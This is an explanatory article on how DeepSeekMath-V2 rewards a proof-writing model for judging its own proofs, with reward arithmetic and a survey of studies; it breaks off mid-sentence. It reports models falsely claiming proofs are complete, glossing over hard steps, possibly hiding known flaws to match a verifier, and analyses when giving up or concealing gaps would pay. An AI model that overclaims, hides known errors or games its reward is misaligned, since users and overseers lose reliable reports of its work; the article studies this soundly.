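# Rewarding Proof-Writing Models for Judging Their Own Proofs Accurately

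## Why do proof-writing models misjudge their own proofs?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. Developers improve them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the score has usually depended only on the mathematics. A newer method also asks the model to judge its own proof, and rewards it when its judgment agrees with a second model's grade. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the main published example, a model of the same name from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The extra reward is meant to correct a known fault in proof-writing models, which tend to rate their own proofs as correct whether or not they are.

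### Proofs, answers and verifiers

A natural-language proof is an argument in words and symbols that shows a human reader, step by step, why a statement must be true. A formal proof does the same job in a programming language such as Lean, and a computer can check every line of it. No program can do that for prose. Somebody has to read the argument, and gaps are easy to miss. Here is a short example, a proof by induction (show the first case, then show that each case yields the next):

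> **Claim.** Stamps of 3 and 5 cents can make every whole amount from 8 cents upward.
>
> **Proof.** One stamp of each kind makes 8 cents. Suppose that some stamps make n cents. Replacing a 5-cent stamp with two 3-cent stamps raises the total by 1, so stamps can also make n + 1 cents. By induction, they can make every whole amount from 8 cents upward.

The claim is true, but the proof is flawed. The step removes a 5-cent stamp, so it fails at 9 cents (3 + 3 + 3), which has none. A complete proof also covers amounts made without 5-cent stamps. Any such amount of 8 cents or more contains at least three 3-cent stamps, and replacing three of them with two 5-cent stamps also adds 1 cent.

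Training a model on mathematics usually means comparing its final answer with a known one. Shao and colleagues give two reasons why this cannot train proof writing. A model can reach the right answer through bad logic or lucky errors, and many problems that ask for a proof have no final answer to compare. In the stamp example, a model that reasons exactly as above will correctly answer 7 when asked for the largest amount that the two stamps cannot make, and it will receive the full reward despite its flawed reasoning.

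Training on final answers also teaches models habits that don't suit proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), experts who read model-written proofs for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) often saw models test a pattern on small cases and then assert it in general. This is a decent way to guess a numerical answer, but it doesn't prove the general claim. One model, QwQ, correctly found that all even numbers satisfied a problem's condition, but then gave only "2" as its boxed answer, a format it had learned from answer-based training.

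A verifier can score proofs, which an answer key cannot do. The verifier is a separately trained language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds, and grades the proof: 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. DeepSeek's team had mathematicians grade a sample of proofs on this scale and trained the verifier to reproduce their grades. The verifier's grade is then used as the reward for the proof generator, the model that writes the proofs. A verifier might reasonably give the stamp proof 0.5, since the missing case is easy to supply, or 0, since the induction fails at its second step.

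### How the reward changes the model

DeepSeek trained its models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which grades each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. The model writes several proofs. The verifier scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each proof's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the proof's *advantage*:

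A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the proof's reward, μ the group's average and σ its standard deviation. (In practice the formula has a tiny constant next to σ, to avoid dividing by zero.) Training then makes every token, meaning every word or piece of a word, slightly more likely if it belongs to a proof with a positive advantage, and slightly less likely if the advantage is negative. A cap limits how much any one update can reinforce or suppress a token. With four proofs of one problem, the arithmetic comes out like this:

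| Proof | Verifier score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | +1.51 |
| Second | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Third | 0 | −0.90 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.90 |

The average score is 0.375, so training reinforces even the half-right proof, which scored 0.5. In a group that scored 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, the same proof would have an advantage of −1.73. If all four proofs score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

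Training applies a single advantage to the whole response, including the model's assessment of its own proof. Two responses might contain the same flawed stamp proof, but one ends "this completes the proof" and the other ends "the case with no 5-cent stamps is still open". If the verifier grades only the proof, both responses get the same score and the same advantage, so the model has no incentive to admit the gap. The reward could even favour the first ending if the admission helps the verifier notice a gap it would otherwise have missed.

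### What the model can tell and what it states

This fits what Shao and colleagues saw. When they asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even where the external verifier easily found flaws. The same generator could repair a proof once somebody else had pointed out the problems. They report the tendency without a count, and they read it as a failure to evaluate: the generator does not examine its own work as rigorously as the verifier does. That may well be right, but a wrong verdict on its own doesn't show it. A model could also notice a flaw and keep quiet about it. Sorting this out requires keeping four things apart, and the stamp proof illustrates all of them:

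- **Whether the proof is correct.** It is not, and no grade changes that.
- **What the verifier says.** It may catch the missing case and give 0.5 or 0, or overlook the case and give 1.
- **What the model can tell.** If the model went back over its proof with care, would it notice that 9 cents leaves no 5-cent stamp to remove?
- **What the model states.** This is its self-verdict, the 1, 0.5 or 0 that it puts on its own proof.

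When a proof omits a case, the model can admit it by giving itself 0.5 and naming the case. A self-verdict of 1 is a false claim, but it can arise in different ways. The model may have overlooked the case, which is an honest mistake. It may have noticed the case and claimed success anyway. Or it may have noticed the case, guessed that the verifier would not, and given itself 1 to match the score it expected from the verifier. These look the same in the written output, and a reward that only compares the self-verdict with the verifier's score cannot distinguish them.

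The verifier's score also only approximates correctness. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in solutions to the 2025 USAMO and asked 20 language models to grade the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and none of the models agreed with the experts that well. The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%, so partial credit is partly subjective.

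A model that correctly rejects a proof may not have found the flaw. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, and much worse when they had to justify their answer in detail.

### Getting better at solving does not bring better checking

As models get better at writing proofs, their ability to judge those proofs may not improve as much. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested a version of this on three small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model with GRPO for 1,000 steps on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. During training, they also had each model judge whether its own answers to the same problems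 were right. Their published curves for the smallest model show it solving more and more problems while its judgement of its own answers fails to keep pace.

The models also judged solutions by a different model, before and after training on solving problems. The smallest model's accuracy went from 45.6% to 46.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The middle one fell from 59.8% to 55.2%. The largest rose from 64.5% to 68.8%, so practice at solving can help with checking, but the gain was modest and the effect was inconsistent across models. Training the models directly on judging their own answers helped all three.

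The models probably misjudge their own work because nothing in the reward depended on their verdict, as one would expect from GRPO's arithmetic. These are small models working on problems with checkable answers, which is quite different from a large model writing olympiad proofs, but DeepSeek's team found much the same gap there.

### How often models overclaim

In the clearest early measurement, Petrov and colleagues gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, with four attempts at each, and had former olympiad contestants grade the proofs. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. Petrov and colleagues mention two notable exceptions among the 264 attempts, both on problem 2, where OpenAI's o3 conceded that it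 could not produce a rigorous solution.

Models have since become far better at writing proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the MathArena evaluation platform. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) records that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad under a standard that gives no credit to a proof missing any essential step.

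A model that writes good proofs can still claim to have proved a false statement. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test gives a model a result from a recent research paper, altered to make it false, and asks for a proof. The model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or says that it cannot prove it, and fails if it claims to have a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%. Stronger provers tended to do better, which gives some support to the theory that Chen and colleagues tested. But GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the olympiad and still claimed to prove most of the false statements. The test is also harsher than ordinary self-assessment, because the request implies that a proof exists, and some models may have failed because they went along with the user.

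Research mathematicians have seen the same behaviour on true statements. In February 2026 the First Proof project, which tests AI on unpublished research problems, found that models produced confident proofs for all ten of its problems, two of which were correct, Scientific American reported. For a second batch, expert referees read 39 submissions from four systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which the AI solutions covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes with a remark that the key claim follows from "standard arguments". One submission relied on a false lemma, which it presented as a consequence of the literature. Another acknowledged that its solution was partial. By the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers could penalise an incorrect solution with a score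 below zero, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result scored zero, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

Could the models have known better? One way to find out is to have a model grade its own proofs in a separate session, as an ordinary grader. Both USAMO studies contain the numbers, here as percentages of the full score:

| Model | Olympiad | Human grade | Model's grade for its own proofs |
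| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 2% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 | 2025 | 4% | 44% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 19% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 47% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 95% | 96% |

In 2025, o3-mini gave its own olympiad proofs more than twenty times the points that experts did, even though it had a marking scheme and a correct solution to grade against. It was about as generous to most of the other models' proofs, so it was not favoring its own. It could not tell a good proof from a bad one, so its false claims may have been largely honest mistakes.

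Lack of ability explains GPT-5.4's results less well. Its grade for its own proofs is little evidence of skill, because nearly all of them were correct and a grader that passed everything would have come close. But its totals for Gemini's and Claude's proofs also matched the human totals of 74.4% and 47.0%, although the human reviewers began from automated grades, which may have made the match closer. So GPT-5.4 could read olympiad proofs critically, but it still claimed to prove 62% of the false statements on BrokenArXiv. Research statements are harder to judge than olympiad proofs, so lack of ability could still account for both results, though they make it less obvious that it is the full explanation.

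The newest measurements are mixed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It estimated its chances at 62% on average and succeeded on 10%. It made these estimates before any proof existed, and picking problems by its own estimates favours those it overestimates, but the gap is very large.

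Yet models of the same generation do admit failure when the answer format offers the option. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave 200 recent conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it answer "proof", "counterexample" or "unresolved", and it answered "unresolved" for 118 of them. Two stronger models then tried those 118 in turn, and 75 stayed unresolved. For each of the 125 claimed resolutions, a fresh copy of the model that had produced it checked the argument. These copies rejected about 16%, so in roughly twenty cases a model rejected an argument that it had itself put forward. No expert has reviewed the results, so some of the rejections may be wrong, and some bad proofs may have passed.

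## How does DeepSeekMath-V2 pay a model for judging its own proof?

A model that earns nothing for an accurate verdict has no reason to give one, so DeepSeek's team put the verdict into the reward. Shao and colleagues have the generator write a proof and then a self-analysis, in which it examines the proof in the verifier's format and ends with a self-verdict of 1, 0.5 or 0. Three checks turn this response into a single number:

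1. A format check looks for both parts and for a score in the expected place.
2. The verifier reads the problem and the proof, and gives the proof its score, s.
3. A meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the self-analysis, and grades the self-analysis. Its score, ms, is also 1, 0.5 or 0.

The verifier does not see the self-analysis when it scores the proof, because its prompt has slots for only a problem and a proof. Admitting in the self-analysis that the proof has a gap therefore can't lower the verifier's score. But if the model writes in the proof itself that the case with no 5-cent stamps is still open, the verifier reads that sentence and could lower the score because of it.

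The reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 · s + 0.24 · R_Z)

where R_Z, the part for the self-analysis, is

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) · ms

R_format is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 if it doesn't, so even a perfect proof gets no reward without a self-verdict. The proof contributes up to 0.76 of the reward and the self-analysis up to 0.24. In R_Z, the factor 1 − |s′ − s| measures how close the self-verdict s′ is to the verifier's score s. It is 1 if they match, 0.5 if they differ by one level, and 0 if one is 1 and the other is 0. The factor ms measures whether the written analysis is sound.

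### What the meta-verifier checks

DeepSeek's team first introduced meta-verification to fix a problem with the verifier, and later applied it to the generator. To train the verifier, experts graded proofs that one of DeepSeek's existing models had written and revised over several rounds. The model worked on 17,503 contest problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, mostly from olympiads and team selection tests, along with recent problems that ask for a proof. Apart from a format check, the verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.

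That reward ignored the verifier's reasons, so a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, cite errors that did not exist, and still earn the full reward. Such a verifier would be of little use to a generator trying to repair its proof. The experts therefore also graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to reproduce those grades. From then on, they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, ms. They also trained the improved verifier to do meta-verification, so one network fills both roles during the generator's training, with a different prompt for each.

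On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this quality, and the verifier had been trained to score well with that same meta-verifier, so part of the rise may reflect what this particular grader accepts. Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a generator trained without ms, so its effect on self-analyses is unknown. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for writing and checking advanced proofs, also describes a verifier trained on a meta-verifier's grades. That verifier's developers, like DeepSeek's, wanted analyses grounded in the mathematics, not just guesses at whether a proof was right.

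DeepSeek instructs the meta-verifier to focus on the defects an analysis names. If none are real, the analysis gets 0. If only some are real, it gets 0.5. If all are real, or the analysis names none, the meta-verifier checks for a verdict that doesn't fit the defects named and for what the instructions call an expression error, such as a miscalculation or an inaccurate restatement of the proof. Either fault lowers the score to 0.5, and an analysis with neither gets 1.

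An expression error is easy to make when analyzing the stamp proof. The proof's induction step fails at 9 cents, so it doesn't establish that 3- and 5-cent stamps can make 10 cents. A self-analysis may include that objection. Adding that the stamps can't make 10 cents would be an expression error, because they can, and a broken argument does not make its conclusion false.

The meta-verifier does not check an analysis's praise for a proof. Under its instructions, it must accept a finding of no errors even if the proof has obvious ones. Used alone, ms would therefore give full reward to a false claim that a proof has no errors.

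Suppose that the verifier has given the stamp proof 0.5 for the missing case. If the meta-verifier applies its rubric correctly, five possible self-analyses earn the following:

| Self-analysis | s′ | ms | R_Z | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the missing case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Finds no issues | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Names the missing case and wrongly disputes that 3 + 5 makes 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
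| Names the missing case but still gives 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Only disputes that 3 + 5 makes 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

Accurately admitting the gap earns the highest reward, but adding one mistaken objection to the real one removes the whole advantage over reporting no issues. A model that names the gap and still gives itself a score of 1 gets a lower reward than a model that never mentions it. That seems harsh on the more informative response, although its score does contradict its analysis.

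### Why R_Z is a product

DeepSeek multiplies the two factors, so R_Z is 0 if either one is 0. Suppose the verifier has scored a proof 0. A model that claims the proof is perfect and lists no issues would have ms = 1, but its verdict is as far from the verifier's as possible, so R_Z is 0. A model that gives the proof 0 and supports this with invented flaws matches the verifier's verdict exactly, but its ms is 0, so R_Z is also 0. If DeepSeek had averaged the two factors, both responses would have received half of the available reward.

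The product rewards a justified verdict but doesn't require the model to report every flaw it knows about. If a proof has two gaps of similar weight, the model can earn the full 0.24 by naming only one in its self-analysis, as long as its verdict matches the verifier's. The meta-verifier checks the listed issues and isn't instructed to look for others. The named gap also doesn't have to be the one that led the verifier to its score, because the meta-verifier's prompt contains the self-analysis but not the verifier's analysis.

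### What each verdict earns

With three possible scores from the verifier and three possible self-verdicts, there are nine combinations. When the meta-verifier fully accepts the self-analysis (ms = 1), the rewards are:

| Verifier's score (s) | Self-verdict 1 | Self-verdict 0.5 | Self-verdict 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

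In each row, the matching verdict earns the highest reward, and each level of disagreement lowers the reward by 0.12. When it is uncertain which row applies, the verdict with the highest expected reward depends on the probability of each row and may not be the matching one.

Shao and colleagues list three incentives that this reward should create. The first is that faithfully admitting errors should earn more than falsely claiming correctness. In the lower two rows, admitting a fatal flaw earns 0.24 while a false claim earns nothing, and admitting a minor flaw earns 0.62 while a false claim earns 0.50. But the incentive covers only errors that the verifier finds. If the verifier overlooks a flaw, the flawed proof falls in the top row, where correct proofs normally belong. For example, if the verifier passes the stamp proof, a model that names the missing case and gives itself 0.5 earns at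 most 0.88, while a model that falsely claims the proof is correct earns 1.00.

The second incentive is that the highest rewards should go to correct proofs that the model recognises as correct. The only cell containing 1.00 is the one where both scores are 1.

A good strategy for the generator should be to find and fix as many issues as possible before it finishes its response. The formula doesn't count repairs directly, but they increase the reward by raising s. Suppose that a model notices the missing case in its stamp proof, and the verifier would notice it too. The model's reward is 0.50 if it doesn't mention the gap and 0.62 if it admits it. If it adds the three-line argument for amounts without 5-cent stamps and then truthfully gives itself 1, its reward is 1.00. Repairing the proof therefore adds 0.50 to the reward, about four times the 0.12 added by admitting the gap.

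The weights also ensure that a model can't get a higher reward by writing a worse proof and judging it accurately. A proof that scores 0.5 earns at least 0.38, even with a worthless self-analysis, while a proof that scores 0 earns at most 0.24. Likewise, a proof that scores 1 earns at least 0.76, while a proof that scores 0.5 earns at most 0.62. With equal weights, a proof that scores 0 would earn 0.50 if its self-analysis were perfect, more than the 0.25 for a proof that scores 0.5 with a worthless one. If the two weights add up to 1, the proof's weight has to be above two thirds to prevent this. Shao and colleagues chose 0.76, which meets this condition, but they don't explain why.

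### How a small bonus acts in training

Because GRPO compares responses to the same problem, the effect of admitting a failed proof depends on the rewards of the other responses in the group. In the earlier group of four proofs, the two failures each had an advantage of −0.90. Suppose each response now includes a self-analysis with ms = 1. The first two self-analyses match the verifier's verdicts, the third makes a false claim, and the fourth states that its proof failed.

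| Response | s | s′ | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | +0.41 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | −1.22 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.59 |

Training still suppresses the admission, but now about half as strongly as the false claim. The fourth response has a negative advantage because its proof was worse than the others, and that advantage also applies to its accurate self-analysis.

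The self-verdict matters much more when every attempt at a problem fails, because it can then determine the whole direction of the update, even though the bonus is a small share of the reward. Suppose that all four proofs score 0, three responses claim success, and one admits failure. A reward for proofs alone would teach the model nothing. With the self-verdicts included, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.24. After division by the standard deviation, the response that admits failure gets an advantage of +1.73, and each false claim gets −0.58. A single perfect proof among three complete failures would get the same +1.73 if only proofs counted.

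The strength of this effect depends on the version of GRPO. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a general-purpose DeepSeek model released shortly afterwards, gives a version that subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation. In that version, the lone admission would have an advantage of only +0.18. Shao and colleagues say they use GRPO but don't give its formula, so the size of the effect in DeepSeekMath-V2 is uncertain, although its direction is the same in both versions.

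### The instructions

DeepSeek's prompt gives the generator the rubric by which the verifier will grade the proof, with the same three levels, so the generator doesn't have to learn from rewards alone what a good self-analysis looks like. The prompt also includes the verifier's rule that a solution relying on a result from a paper can't score 1 unless it proves that result. This rule would disallow the appeals to "standard arguments" that referees found in AI solutions to research problems.

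The prompt then instructs the model to look for problems in its own solution, fix as many as it can, and continue until it can make no further progress. The model may give itself 1 only if it cannot find any issues. If it finds issues it cannot fix, the prompt says that "it's totally ok to faithfully present the issues in your final response". The prompt describes the worst response as a wrong solution that the model either lies about being correct or claims is correct without checking carefully. The warning ends with "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

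In the self-analysis, DeepSeek requires the model to re-examine the key steps of its proof, or the steps it doubted, before settling on a score. If a step is right, the model should explain why it doubted the step and why the step holds, and if a step is wrong, it should explain the error and how it affects the solution.

The instruction and the reward therefore encourage the same behavior. DeepSeek tells the model that honest admissions are acceptable and false claims are the worst outcome, and when the verifier marks a proof down, an admission earns more reward than a false claim. Aligning the two makes practical sense, because a model that already follows the instruction some of the time gives GRPO good examples to reinforce. It also makes the cause of any improvement harder to identify. If the trained model admits more gaps, it may have learned that admissions earn more reward, or it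 may have become better at following a prompt that asks for them. Separating these explanations would take a run with the same prompt and no reward for the self-analysis, which Shao and colleagues do not report.

Another difference is that the prompt concerns issues the model has found, while the reward depends on the verifier's score. If the model finds a gap that the verifier misses, following the prompt lowers its reward by 0.12, and hiding the gap would go undetected despite the threat that cheating will come to light.

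### Training the verifier and the generator in turn

DeepSeek trained its models in repeated rounds. In each round, the team trained the verifier first, then started the generator from a copy of it, so the generator could already grade proofs when its own training began. The prompt's remark that the model can already rate its own solution is therefore fairly accurate.

From the second round onward, the verifier started from a checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that combined the previous round's proving and checking skills. The team produced it by rejection fine-tuning, which means sampling many outputs, keeping the good ones, and training the model to imitate them. A single series of models thus carried both skills forward, and DeepSeek's final generator can write and verify proofs.

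Better generators write proofs whose flaws are harder to find, so the verifier needed new examples in every round. At first, human experts labelled them with the help of several verifier analyses per proof. Later the team automated the work:

- The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
- For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
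- If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
- If no problem survives this process, the proof gets a 1.
- In the remaining cases the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures.

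This order of training makes the self-analysis reward, R_Z, easier for the generator to earn, because the generator starts as a copy of the verifier whose scores it must match. R_Z has the same form as the reward that trained the verifier, except that the verifier was rewarded for matching an expert's score, or later an automatic label. The generator probably also misses some of the same errors as the verifier. When both overlook the same gap in a proof, the response earns the full 1.00 despite falsely claiming that the proof is complete.

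It also makes the original fault harder to explain. Shao and colleagues don't say whether the generator that overrated its own proofs started out as a verifier. If it did, it must have either lost some of its skill at checking while learning to write proofs, or kept the skill and not applied it to its own work.

### Later uses of the reward

DeepSeek reused the method almost immediately. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek trained an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with DeepSeekMath-V2's dataset and reward method to improve the variant's mathematical proofs.

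In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) largely followed DeepSeek's design when they trained a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra by reinforcement learning. However, they set the weight of the proof to 1 and that of the self-analysis to 0, so only the proof was rewarded. They give no reason for this change. Together with two other versions of Nemotron, the model scored 30 points out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one more than a gold medal required. Evidently, a developer can build a strong proof-writing system without rewarding it for judging its own proofs.

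Moshkov and colleagues still asked their models for self-evaluations at the olympiad, though they had not rewarded the models for accurate ones. They kept DeepSeek's warning against lying in their standard prompt, and in several other prompts they asked the model to name the exact step that was still unproven if it couldn't complete the proof. To choose which proofs to submit, however, they relied on separate judging runs and told those judges to ignore any self-evaluation or claimed score in a solution.

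## Which verdict pays best when the model is unsure?

A self-verdict earns the most reward when it matches the verifier's score, but the generator has to choose it before seeing the score, often without being sure that its proof works. The DeepSeekMath-V2 paper (Shao et al.) lists the intended incentives but doesn't work out how uncertainty affects them. The calculations below do that for the published formula.

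Two assumptions keep the calculations simple. The first is that the verifier is always right, so a belief about its score is also a belief about the proof. Real verifiers make mistakes, which changes the incentives. The second is that the generator chooses whatever has the highest expected reward. No model literally does this arithmetic, but training on many proofs pushes a model towards the verdicts that received the highest reward in similar cases.

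### The best verdict is a median

The verifier scores the proof without seeing the self-verdict, so the self-verdict affects only R_Z, the part of the reward for the self-analysis. Suppose for now that the meta-verifier gives every analysis the full ms = 1. The best verdict is then the one with the highest expected value of 1 − |s′ − s|. If the model gives its proof a 40% chance of scoring 1, a 30% chance of 0.5 and a 30% chance of 0, the three verdicts compare as follows:

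| Self-verdict | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.45 |

The best verdict is 0.5, even though the model considers a score of 1 the most likely. In general, a verdict of 1 is better than 0.5 only if the model thinks a score of 1 is more than 50% likely, and a verdict of 0 is better than 0.5 only if it thinks a score of 0 is more than 50% likely. The best verdict is therefore the median of the model's belief, which is the score at which the probabilities, added up from the lowest score, reach one half.

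*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that any penalty based on absolute distance favours the median, whereas one based on squared distance favours the mean. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process behind the prices and predicted the true mean every day, but scored slightly worse on absolute error than another who predicted 0.05 every day.

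For proofs, the median doesn't show a reader how confident the model is. Suppose a model expects its proof to score either 1 or 0. Its best verdict is 1 whether it is 55% or 99% confident that the proof will score 1, although 45% of the verdicts given at 55% confidence would be false claims. A model could therefore have perfectly calibrated confidence, earn the highest possible expected reward, and still make many false claims.

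The middle verdict, 0.5, is also ambiguous. It is meant for proofs with minor errors, but a model also does best by stating 0.5 when it estimates a 45% chance that its proof will score 1, a 45% chance of 0 and only a 10% chance of 0.5.

### The threshold for claiming success

A self-verdict resembles a choice between answering a question and declining to answer. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, set out the standard rule for that choice. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ, then answering pays when the chance of being right is above

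λ / (1 + λ)

In DeepSeek's reward, a verdict of 1 scores 0.24 more than a verdict of 0 if the proof is right and 0.24 less if it is wrong. The gain and the loss are equal, so λ is 1 and the threshold is 50%. Changing the 0.24 weight would change both equally and leave the threshold at 50%. To get a threshold of 90%, DeepSeek would have to penalize a false claim nine times as heavily as wrongly rejecting a good proof.

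The meta-verifier lowers the threshold. An analysis that lists no issues can easily get ms = 1, but a model that reports failure has to name a real flaw, and it may name the wrong one. If analyses of failed proofs get ms = 0.8 on average, correctly admitting failure adds only 0.24 × 0.8 to the reward, so λ falls to 0.8 and the threshold to 44%. If the average is 0.5, the threshold falls to 33%.

Including the meta-verifier also weakens the case for the middle verdict. In the 40-30-30 example, a model that states 0.5 should name a defect. If the proof is in fact complete, that defect isn't real, and the meta-verifier should give the analysis 0. Stating 0.5 is then worth at most 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, while stating 1 is still worth 0.55, so the best verdict changes from 0.5 to 1.

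Other designs have different thresholds, which are sometimes unstated. In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) train models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model solves a problem and judges its solution in one response, as in DeepSeek's method. A correct answer earns 1.0 if the model judges it correct and 0.5 if it judges it wrong, while a wrong answer earns 0.25 if the model judges it wrong and nothing if it judges it correct. Compared with judging an answer wrong, judging it correct therefore gains 0.5 if the answer is correct and loses 0.25 if it is wrong. This puts the threshold at one third, so a model that is 40% sure of its answer does best by calling it correct. Pan and colleagues chose these numbers to favour correct solutions and encourage accurate verdicts, but the larger bonus for recognising a correct answer also encourages overclaiming.

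### Does it pay to give up?

Under DeepSeek's reward, a model that writes a completely failed proof and accurately says so gets 0.24. A model could guarantee this reward by writing an obviously broken proof, identifying the flaw and scoring the proof 0. Would this ever earn more than a real attempt?

Let p be the chance that a real attempt scores 1, and suppose that it otherwise scores 0. On a hard problem p is small, so the best verdict on the attempt is 0. If the proof turns out to be right, the response earns 0.76 for the proof and nothing for the self-analysis. If it is wrong, the response earns 0.24. The expected reward is

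0.76p + 0.24(1 − p) = 0.24 + 0.52p

which is more than 0.24 for any p above 0. A real attempt always pays better if the meta-verifier gives full marks to the analysis of every failure.

It may not, because the flaw in a deliberately broken proof is easy to describe, while the flaw in a serious attempt can be hard to find. Suppose that analyses of serious failures get ms = 0.8 on average. A failed attempt then earns 0.192, and the expected reward of trying is

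0.76p + 0.192(1 − p) = 0.192 + 0.568p

This is below 0.24 when p is less than 0.048 / 0.568, or about 8.5%. If m is the average ms for serious failures, giving up pays better when

p < 0.24(1 − m) / (0.76 − 0.24m)

The condition is stricter for a model that can correctly judge, after a real attempt, whether it succeeded. Such a model scores its proof 1 when it succeeds, so a success earns 1.00 and the 0.76 in the denominator becomes 1.

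| Average ms for serious failures | Giving up pays if the model can't recognise success | Giving up pays if it can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | never | never |
| 0.9 | p below 4.4% | p below 3.1% |
| 0.8 | p below 8.5% | p below 5.9% |
| 0.5 | p below 18.8% | p below 13.6% |

Partial credit makes giving up less attractive. With m = 0.8, a model with no chance of a complete proof still does better by trying if it has at least a 17% chance of scoring 0.5. The gain from giving up is also small, at most 0.048 for the same m. A penalty on long responses could outweigh such small differences and favor giving up, since a broken proof can be very short. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek kept a reduced length penalty when it reused this reward for the Speciale variant, but it is unclear whether the penalty applied to proofs.

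Shao and colleagues don't report any deliberately broken proofs or give the average ms for failed attempts, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's generator ever had an incentive to give up. They also prompt the model to give the best solution it can, and training can only reinforce giving up if the model sometimes does it.

A model did learn to give up under a more extreme reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model already trained to answer questions correctly and then rewarded it only for stating its confidence accurately. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which was perfectly accurate because every answer was wrong. DeepSeek's large reward for the proof should prevent a collapse this complete, because solving even a few problems earns a much higher reward than failing at all of them.

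### When every proof in a group fails

When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO can strongly reinforce an admission, as the earlier example of four failed proofs showed. A larger group shows how little this depends on the size of the bonus. Suppose the model writes eight proofs of a problem and the verifier gives all of them 0. In two responses the model admits failure, and in six it claims success. Let w be the weight of the self-analysis. If ms is 1, each admission earns w and each false claim earns 0. The average reward is w/4, and the standard deviation is about 0.433w, so the advantages are

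- admission: (w − w/4) / 0.433w = +1.73
- false claim: (0 − w/4) / 0.433w = −0.58

The weight cancels. A weight of 0.01 would give practically the same advantages as DeepSeek's 0.24. He and colleagues derive the general result for groups that contain only two different rewards. If a share ρ of the responses gets the higher reward, the advantages are

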